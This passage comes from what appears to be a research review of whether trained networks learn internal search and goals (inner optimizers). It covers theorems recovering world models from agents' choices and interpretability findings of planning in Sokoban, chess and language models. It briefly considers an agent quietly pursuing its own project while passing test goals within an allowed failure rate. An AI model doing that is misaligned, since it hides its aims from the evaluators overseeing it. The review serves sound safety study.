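and the approximation becomes exact, in proportion, as K grows. If it held exactly for a million-bit program, the sum would be about 50,000. A program half as long would need about 26,000, so small weights really do go with short programs here.

This weakens only one part of Vendrov's objection. Musat's networks can loop for as long as a computation takes, so the theorem doesn't penalize running time, and the program it favours could be as slow as bogosort. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. For ordinary networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates small weights to small circuits. A circuit contains a separate component for every operation, so repeating a step 20 times makes that part of the circuit 20 times as large. In such a network, keeping the weights small seems to limit total computation, which supports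 Vendrov's view unless search is the way to do the task with the least computation.

Bushnaq's later work also ties simplicity to a limit on computation. *From SLT to AIT* (2025) considers an idealized learner that starts with all parameter settings equally likely and updates on evidence. If one setting predicts the data well, the learner's total error is at most that setting's error plus a chosen tolerance and a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the share of all settings that give nearly the same outputs grows. A large share therefore has the same role as a short description in Wentworth's argument, but only among functions that the network has enough computation to calculate. It is still an open question which networks favour the same functions as a preference for short programs with limited running time would.

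The result may also have little bearing on gradient descent, which does not consider all settings at once. A comment on *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* argues that learning by local steps is typically a completely different algorithm from this kind of updating. On present evidence, Wentworth's argument is weakest for a single pass through a transformer, where repeated steps take both time and parameters, and stronger for systems that can loop.

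### Reaching a search procedure in small steps

Even a compact, effective search procedure that needs little computation might never appear, because gradient descent has to reach it gradually. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimizer reachable if a series of small changes can lead to it while improving performance more or less steadily. The improvement can be less steady if the training method is better at escaping designs that no small change improves.

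*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that such a path is unlikely. Gradient descent calculates each parameter's change as if the others stayed the same, while a search loop needs several parts that are of little use separately. This is a real obstacle, but the essay overstates it. Gradient descent changes all the parameters at each step, so different parts can develop together if each is at least slightly useful along the way. For example, a chess player who can judge positions chooses better moves even without looking ahead. Looking one move ahead then helps a little, and looking two moves ahead helps more.

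Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way for the parts of a search procedure to develop. People plan, so a system that has to predict people may need to represent planning, and could then use the same machinery to make its own plans. This could happen even in tasks that don't mention people, if people produced the training data. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so the suggestion applies more to them than to the maze-solving systems in the standard examples.

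Hubinger and colleagues also list features of the training method that could favour or discourage search:

- Larger networks can express more algorithms, so training has more chance of finding one that searches. But a network with room to spare also has less need to compress its policy.
- A penalty on running time should push training toward heuristics worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never an inner optimizer, though they call this speculative.
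- Memory that lasts from one step to the next weakens the effect of any limit on the computation in each step.
- Developers can build search in. The game-playing program AlphaZero uses a hand-written search through future moves and learns only the heuristics that guide it, so its network has less need to learn a search of its own.

Building search into a system removes some of the uncertainty about what algorithm it runs, but its objective is still a concern because the network may learn the scores the search uses to compare outcomes. Vendrov points out that search can also appear in the code a model writes. If a user asks for a program to solve some problem, a language model that does not itself search might write one that searches for whatever scores highest on a simple objective, because human programmers often write such programs.

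### The comparison with evolution

Human evolution is the best-known example of a training-like process producing an inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants with animals. Evolution tuned plants' responses directly and had to spread that tuning over many different conditions, so the responses are fairly simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they perceive, and humans do this so well that they can act sensibly in situations none of their ancestors faced. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that inner optimizers can arise this way.

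The evolution of general learning and planning in humans is poor evidence that gradient descent would produce them too. Evolution shapes the brain only indirectly, by selecting the DNA that guides its growth. The human genome has about three billion letters, or at most 750 megabytes of information, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to find a compact recipe, and a general method of learning or planning is one. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every parameter directly. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which leaves a lot of room for special rules.

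In the discussion of Vendrov's post, one commenter played down the bottleneck because they thought search was so useful that humans would have needed it anyway. The commenter noted that people can build a steam engine without generations of breeding for better engine-builders, and doubted that a bundle of heuristics could do this without a long process of trial and error. Vendrov attributed human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. The commenter replied that culture does not make search unimportant. That is fair, since someone had to come up with the knowledge that others copied.

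Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, identifies another difference between evolution and gradient descent. When an animal dies, almost everything it learned in its lifetime is lost, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Evolution therefore strongly favors animals that learn quickly for themselves. Gradient descent keeps its progress, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step left. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly distinguish treating evolution as the source of a network's starting point, which learning then improves, from using it as the only optimizer. Genetic algorithms take the second approach, randomly changing the weights of the best networks in each generation. They can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent, with no learning during a network's lifetime.

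Another argument, from 2026, is that gradient descent favours narrower adaptations than natural selection does. Natural selection acts on a mutation's effect over a whole life, so a mutation that helps in many situations gains an advantage each time. Gradient descent calculates which changes would improve the answer to each training example and averages them, and critics expect this to produce many local improvements instead of one general ability. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly contrasts coarse selection over generations with precise changes to individual weights, but presents the precision as an advantage. It can give a network complex concepts that breeding could hardly put into a genome.

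But the averaging weakens the critics' argument. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 examples. A change that improves every answer by 0.01 raises the average by 0.01, while a special rule that improves a single answer by 1 raises it by only 0.001. Gradient descent will therefore favour a general improvement too, as long as a small step towards it already helps. The remaining difference is that a random mutation can occasionally make a large change that no series of small improvements would have reached. Even so, natural selection has produced far more species that rely on narrow abilities than species that can plan for almost any goal.

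## What theorems prove about the internals of general agents

Compactness, computing limits and the need to learn in small steps all affect how likely training is to produce search, but none of them settles whether it will. A theorem linking competence to internal structure could, because any capable enough system would then have that structure, however training produced it. To support the argument about inner optimizers, the theorem would have to show that the trained model contains a world model, a search process that uses it, and a represented goal that directs the search. Since 2025, researchers have proved a good deal about the world model but almost nothing about the search process or the goal.

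### Garrabrant's question and Wentworth's

Dovetail traces the recent history of the agent-like structure conjecture to a short 2019 post by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He conceded that the question was not yet well specified. The answer is trivially yes if agent-like behaviour is defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. He wanted definitions that would make the claim both true and useful.

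A giant lookup table looks like a counterexample. It lists the action a skilled agent would take after every possible sequence of observations, so over a limited time it can copy any agent's behaviour exactly, without a world model or search. Garrabrant replied that something has to fill in the table, and that perhaps only an agent-like process could find the right entries. Similarly, a short program could print every possible table, but someone would have to pick out the good one. He therefore widened the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

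This wider version may well be true, but it doesn't support the argument about inner optimizers. Every trained network has an optimizer, gradient descent, in its causal history, so even a network made entirely of heuristics would fit the wider version. A bottle cap fits it too, because a person designed it. The argument requires an optimizer inside the network, because the network's internals determine what it does in situations that training didn't cover.

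Lookup tables are also impractical. If there are two possible observations at each step, a table covering every sequence of 100 observations needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that a program containing a large enough table is longer than one that computes the same answers, even if the table's entries are encoded as efficiently as possible. A limit on program length would therefore exclude large tables. But it would still allow some programs that don't plan, such as a rule for following the left wall of a maze, which is much shorter than a planning program.

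Wentworth's version of the conjecture, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, is about the system itself. In this version, "steering" means robustly moving far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. "Very probably" means that the chance that such a system has the required internals should approach 1 as, for example, the model gets larger or the optimization behind it gets stronger.

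The word "robustly" matters a lot here. One commenter imagined setting up a computer to wait a day and then take over many others through an unknown security flaw. The computer would change a large part of the internet without modelling or planning anything. Another commenter answered that this works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan might look for another one.

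Wentworth also asks for the system's parts to be separate. The only useful information passing between the search process and the rest of the system should be the goal going in and the plan coming out. The world model should take in observations and answer the search process's queries. He allows for some noise, such as an occasional bit flipped by a cosmic ray.

One commenter described an agent that would fail this test. It starts with a rough plan, samples many possible models of the world, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models that score better as models. Eventually it should reach the same plan as an agent that first forms its beliefs about the world and then plans, though generally with more computation. It never stores a model of its overall beliefs, but it still searches for a plan that scores well, so a network that learned to work this way could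 be an inner optimizer. The argument therefore doesn't need Wentworth's clean separation. Separation matters more to researchers who want to find the search process in a network or give it a different goal.

Wentworth sets a higher bar for refuting the conjecture than for proving it. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a refutation has to rule out all of them. He says that if someone showed him a counterexample, he might conclude that his description of the problem had left something out. That is reasonable while the terms are still vague, but if every counterexample leads to a narrower definition of steering, the conjecture could end up true by definition, which Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

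### Why behaviour alone earns no credit

Wentworth does not count proofs that a system behaves as if it had a certain structure. This excludes some well-known results he had listed in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem, in his sense, shows what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or machine-learning training will favour across a broad class of environments. He expected most such theorems to cover only one aspect of an agent.

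Coherence theorems, for example, apply to an agent when no other strategy does at least as well as its own in every possible outcome and better in some. Under the theorems' assumptions, the agent chooses as if it assigned a probability and a value to each outcome and picked the best option on average. But a lookup table could make the same choices, so the probabilities and values may exist only in an observer's description of the agent.

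The Good Regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, has a similar weakness. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must choose its actions without randomness. This is much less than the claim people often cite it for, that anything which controls a system well must be a model of that system. The "model" in the theorem is the controller's rule for acting, even if that rule is to do the same thing in every state, so a heater that is always on could qualify.

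### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove the stronger claim that a general agent's choices contain accurate information about how its environment works. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Each action in each state has some probability of leading to any given next state. These transition probabilities are enough to simulate the environment, so a world model here means a good estimate of them.

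The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step, or eventually. An evaluator can string simple goals into a sequence or offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

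The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving a goal must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, although its proof uses only a small set of them.

The proof uses either-or goals to recover the probabilities. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.7, and that the door then swings shut. The evaluator asks the agent to push the door ten times and have either at most r pushes succeed or more than r. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, for example by stepping left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".

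If r is 6, "more than r" is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance. If r is 7, its chance drops to 38 per cent, so a perfect agent switches to "at most r". The evaluator raises r from 0 to 10, notes where the agent switches, and learns that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. But if δ is 0.1, it can choose the less likely option only when that option's chance is at least nine-tenths of the other's, which limits the error. The evaluator can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

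If P̂ is the estimate that this procedure gives, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001, so making the goals about 100 times deeper reduces the maximum error tenfold. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives an estimate within about 0.022 at depth 10,001.

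The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error can reach 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

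This theorem applies to agents that generalize across goals in a single fixed world. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier studied agents that adapt to changes in the world itself, which requires strictly more knowledge. For instance, such an agent has to know which of two linked variables causes the other, while an agent that only receives new goals may not need to know this.

### Agents with only immediate goals

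Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If pushing a door works 90 per cent of the time and pulling works 40 per cent, the agent should push. It should also push if the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. Because the agent acts the same way in both cases, the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

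This shows that short-sighted agents can behave perfectly without a world model, though they may still have one. It also places a condition on the argument's first premise, that training selects for competence across many tasks. Competence at many one-step tasks would not require a world model in this sense. The theorem applies to goals with several steps, where the agent has to weigh one uncertain course of action against another.

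### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random among actions, and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two branches of an either-or goal always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so it could meet a looser limit even though its choices revealed nothing.

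Cifuentes also recovers the probabilities from much simpler goals. A goal such as "exactly five successes in ten tries" covers 252 different sequences of outcomes, while each simpler goal covers just two. Suppose that an action works with probability 0.3, and the agent may aim either for one success or for several failures in a row. Three failures in a row have a 34 per cent chance, so a perfect agent prefers them to the single success. Four in a row have only a 24 per cent chance, so it prefers the success. From these two choices, it follows that the probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

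The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is possible because the evaluator defines the goals in terms of the true states, which the agent may never identify, and sets no deadline. After its first action, the agent can act at random, and in this kind of environment it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. All the agent's skill lies in the initial choice between branches, and it can achieve a goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if slow agents were penalized.

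This extension therefore shows that an agent which bets correctly on what will happen must have information about the probabilities. It does not show that the agent can steer competently, because the agent's actions after the bet may show no intelligence.

### Average performance and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) bases its whole approach on betting and replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average performance. Suppose one side of a bet has a 75 per cent chance of winning. An agent that picks the wrong side 3 per cent of the time wins 73.5 per cent of its bets instead of 75, a shortfall of 2 per cent of the best possible rate. Conversely, an agent with a small average shortfall seldom picks the wrong side when the odds are clearly uneven.

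When the agent can see the true state, this again gives an estimate of the transition probabilities. With an average shortfall of 2 per cent and 10,000 trials in each goal, one version of the bound on the average error is about 0.047, plus a very small term. About 0.017 of this comes from the limited number of trials and shrinks as that number grows, while the other 0.03 comes from the agent's mistakes and is not reduced by more trials. Average performance is more realistic to measure than performance on the worst goal, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because the model could be badly wrong about a few transitions if it is accurate about the rest.

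For hidden states, Nayebi states the bets in terms of future observations, which avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's extension. Each test fixes a sequence of actions and asks the agent to bet on whether some observation will follow. The agent then needs memory. For example, a robot might face two corridors that look the same, which it could tell apart only by remembering which way it had turned. In one, the next door leads to a charger 75 per cent of the time, and in the other 25 per cent. A robot whose memory is the same in both corridors has to bet the same way in both, so its average success rate is 50 per cent, a third below the best possible rate of 75 per cent. A robot with a smaller shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

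Simple bets still can't reveal the probabilities themselves. Someone who bets that a door will open may think the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent. Nayebi proves that this ambiguity can remain even if the evaluator can offer a perfect agent every possible bet of this kind. The evaluator can remedy this by offering a lottery with known odds as the alternative. An agent that prefers a 70 per cent lottery to betting on the door presumably puts the door's chance below 70 per cent, and the evaluator can narrow the range by repeating the offer with different lotteries.

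One of the corollaries concerns "informational modularity", which sounds close to what Wentworth wants. If an evaluator tests an agent on several separate groups of tasks, a good agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter to each group. This does not show that the agent has separate components, because a single memory with no separate parts could preserve all of those distinctions.

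According to another corollary, agents that face several kinds of situation calling for opposite bets must keep track of which kind they are in. Nayebi compares this to the way emotions influence behaviour across many tasks. Such an internal variable might last a long time and affect much of what the agent does, but it would be a record of the agent's circumstances, not a goal.

### World models that are accurate only in parts

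*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any real agent could meet a fixed failure rate on every goal. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses without randomness and considers only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some long enough goal on which the agent does worse. One reason to expect this is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete each stage is only about 37 per cent as likely to complete 100 stages in a row, and less than 1 per cent as likely to complete 500.

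This weakens one of the original theorem's more striking consequences, that the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the goals get deeper and the failure rate stays the same. Imperfect agents of this kind can't keep that rate constant as depth increases indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which sets a maximum depth.

Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's choices on these goals are consistent with a low failure rate. If so, they certify the transition, and the error in its recovered probability is at most

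1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this comes to about 0.037, half the original bound. At n = 10,001 it is still 0.031, much worse than the original 0.0075, because the second term doesn't shrink with depth. The new bound is therefore more useful for goals of moderate depth, which a real agent is more likely to handle reliably.

To certify a transition, the evaluator must already know its true probability or have a very good estimate. The procedure can therefore check what the agent knows, but it can't uncover facts about the environment that the evaluator lacks. If a transition fails certification, the procedure can't determine whether the agent has a poor model of it or has a good model and plans badly.

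Lu and colleagues tried this on agents in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, an agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the best route, but with a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. They had built these agents to plan over a model estimated from random exploration, so the experiment shows that certification can find the reliable parts of a known planner's model, but it is not evidence that training produces planners.

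An uneven world model could still be enough for dangerous plans, since success often depends on a few critical steps. But it makes it harder to infer what an agent knows from its broad competence. Good performance on many tasks shows that the agent knows about the transitions those tasks depend on, but may show little about its knowledge of other transitions.

### From a world model to a planner with a goal

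All these results establish a world model by showing that an evaluator can work one out from the agent's choices, which doesn't show that the model is inside the agent. Similarly, a reader could work out the tides from a ferry timetable that always avoids low water, but no part of the timetable is a model of the tides. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to any policy that performs well enough, whatever produces its actions. That includes a giant lookup table with good entries, which the conjecture was supposed to exclude.

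For a neural network, the theorem implies that the information is somewhere in the network, because the network's internal activity determines its choices. The information might be in a compact component that other parts use, or spread across thousands of heuristics. Richens and colleagues' method needs no access to the network's internals. They count this as an advantage, because the method then works on systems whose developers keep the internals private, but it also means the method can't show how the network stores or uses the information. They state that they have not proved that the agent uses the model to plan.

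The tests in the proofs don't require much planning either. An agent could pass the either-or tests with a stored list of probabilities, a rule for comparing r with the expected number of successes, and directions to each state. The list would be a world model, but the agent would compare only the two plans the evaluator offered. In Nayebi's tests for hidden states, the evaluator prescribes the actions, so a system that only made forecasts could pass.

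Competence on all the goals that the original theorem covers would be much harder to achieve this way. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent grows exponentially). No system could store a separate answer for each, so it would need some way of building plans out of reusable parts. This makes search more plausible, but it is an argument from compactness, with the weaknesses already described. The theorems strengthen that argument a little, because an accurate world model is a large part of what a planner needs, and a network that already has one may have less to learn before search becomes useful.

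The remaining gap is that the theorem doesn't show that an agent has a standing goal, which the fourth premise of the argument requires. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives actions from a world model and a goal, and with inferring an agent's goal from its actions and a model of its world. Their theorem instead derives the world model from the agent's actions and its goal. The evaluator therefore has to know the goal from the start and supplies a different one with each query, so these agents, like the navigation app, need no goal of their own.

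The theorems also don't rule out such a goal. Many of the test goals only have to be met eventually, so an agent could spend a long time on its own project between sub-goals without failing. It could also give up some success on the test goals for that project, as long as it stayed within the permitted failure rate.

No one has proved the full conjecture. In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for an exact statement and a proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of a weaker claim, with the prize shrinking to nothing over about a year. Altair led a small team on the problem in early 2024. They outlined a theorem that would rule out policies that perform too poorly or take too long to describe, then show that the remaining ones must be highly agent-like. But the outline depends on a mathematical definition of how agent-like a policy is, which they didn't have. Later work has turned to control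 theory, including a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that also concerns information rather than separate parts. It relates how far a controller can narrow down outcomes to how much information it has about its environment.

The table shows how much each result establishes about the three things that the argument needs.

| Result | World model | Search | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | Choices fit some set of probabilities, which may be false | Nothing | Choices fit some set of values |
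| Good Regulator theorem | A rule for acting, which may ignore the state | Nothing | The theorem assumes one |
| Richens and colleagues, goals with several steps | Choices determine approximate transition probabilities | Nothing | Evaluator supplies it |
| Richens and colleagues, immediate goals | Perfect behaviour does not require one | Nothing | Evaluator supplies it |
| Cifuentes | Recovery also works with randomness and hidden states, if goals refer to true states | Nothing | Evaluator supplies it |
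| Nayebi | Good average performance requires predictive information and memory | Nothing | Evaluator supplies it |
| Lu and colleagues | Accurate estimates for certified transitions only | Nothing | Evaluator supplies it |

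## Planning and rules of thumb found inside trained networks

Researchers can use the theorems about general agents to infer a network's internals from its choices. They can also examine the internals directly, and in recent years they have found small-scale planning in several networks that nobody built to plan. They have also found many stored rules, sometimes in the same networks.

Most of this work combines probes with interventions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as an agent's later moves, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its future outputs, although counting like this takes no planning.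 In an intervention, researchers test whether the network uses the information by altering the internal activity and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should if that activity were a plan.

An experiment of this kind can show that a network represents a future state or action, that it compares alternative plans, or that it represents a goal researchers can change. A network that represents the future is an inner optimizer only if it also compares alternative plans and scores them against an objective.

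### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares, the agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game very well through model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the agent neither a model of the game nor a planning algorithm. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. This suggested that it was planning, but complicated heuristics might have had the same effect.

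In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the memory of a DRC agent that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent's memory has a separate position for each square, and it runs the same three layers three times before every move. The researchers trained probes on the memory for a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

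When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the memory first held a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the decoded plans kept getting more accurate.

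For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this happened in 90 to 99 per cent of levels that tested the agent's own path and in 56 to 81 per cent of levels that tested a box's path. With random patterns of similar size, the success rates were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent, respectively.

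This is strong evidence that the agent represents its future actions and relies on those representations when it moves. The evidence that it compares plans is weaker, because it came from looking at individual examples. The interventions changed the route but not the targets, so they didn't show that the agent's goal could be changed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in another DRC network and found the same main components in four more. They could read the plans without probes. Of the 96 grids in the network's memory, 59 hold plans. Roughly, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 grids had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing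 only 37 of the 59, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

The network's weights extend each route a few squares at a time. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes would push a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one of the routes soon disappeared from the network's memory. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

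So there is causal evidence that plans compete in this network, though the outcome depends more on which plan forms first than on which is better. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, which favoured short routes, but the strength of a route in the memory does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

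The researchers conclude that the agent is an inner optimizer, and that its learned values differ from the reward in a harmless way. Calling it an inner optimizer is reasonable if a preference for routes that reach a target counts as an explicitly represented objective. But its search is not general-purpose, because the weights that extend the routes encode how things move in Sokoban, and the network has learned to plan only for the targets on the board. Within the game, the algorithm is fairly flexible. By making those weights 1.4 times as strong, the researchers got an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

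The network's design suits the task unusually well because it has a memory position for every square and can loop, which makes a search procedure much more compact. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this kind of loop, and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

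### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes in a position and suggests a move in a single pass. To get puzzles on which simple rules of thumb would probably fail, the researchers chose about 22,500 that this network solves but a smaller one does not.

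In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network has separate internal activity for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could take the square where the player's second move would land and replace its activity with activity from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, the average effect was large enough to cut the chance of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square they had altered and the square of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent on average to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

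A single connection in the network carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect equivalent to reducing a 50 per cent chance to 18 per cent or less. A probe could predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

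Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal chances. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if its choice depended on where both lines led. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though those of the seventh were faint. Different parts of the network were important for positions that led to checkmate and positions that did not. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

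Leela's look-ahead also competes with rules of thumb. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers made the network put less emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

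The intervention changed the network's preference for safe play rather than its goal of winning. Leela's network has another output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Each rating takes a separate pass through the network, so the ratings were not available when the network chose its move. Even so, the network had found the correct move and could rate its result as better, yet it played a different one. Someone who discovered only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

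Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the evaluations of another chess engine, Stockfish, and it approached grandmaster strength without an external search program. Its playing strength doesn't show whether it relies on heuristics alone, because Leela's network, which Jenner and colleagues consider at least as strong, looks ahead internally.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

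Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept or word. They then asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

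Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

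Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a represented goal that researchers can change, because the model writes a different line to suit the new word. But the goal lasts for only one line. The model also represents alternatives, since both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but the experiment doesn't show that it composes a line for each and picks the better one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples may not be typical.

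Later studies disagree about how common this kind of planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the researchers found no sign of planning, because features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write the word. On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" at the end of the command. When the researchers suppressed a feature for that "1" several words before it was due, the model closed the bracket without writing it.

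By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call this kind of planning universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for instance, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with these two endings, and added it to the model's activity at the end of the first line. The second line then tended to end in the new rhyme, and the words before it often changed too. One model's "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

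Changing a model's rhyme doesn't prove that the model was planning ahead, because a model that improvises can look back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) intervened separately on the last word of the first line and on the line break after it. In the largest models from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But replacing that activity had much effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept relying on the last word of the first line. They could still have used that word to prepare for the rhyme, so the result is evidence against plans at the line break, but not against planning in general.

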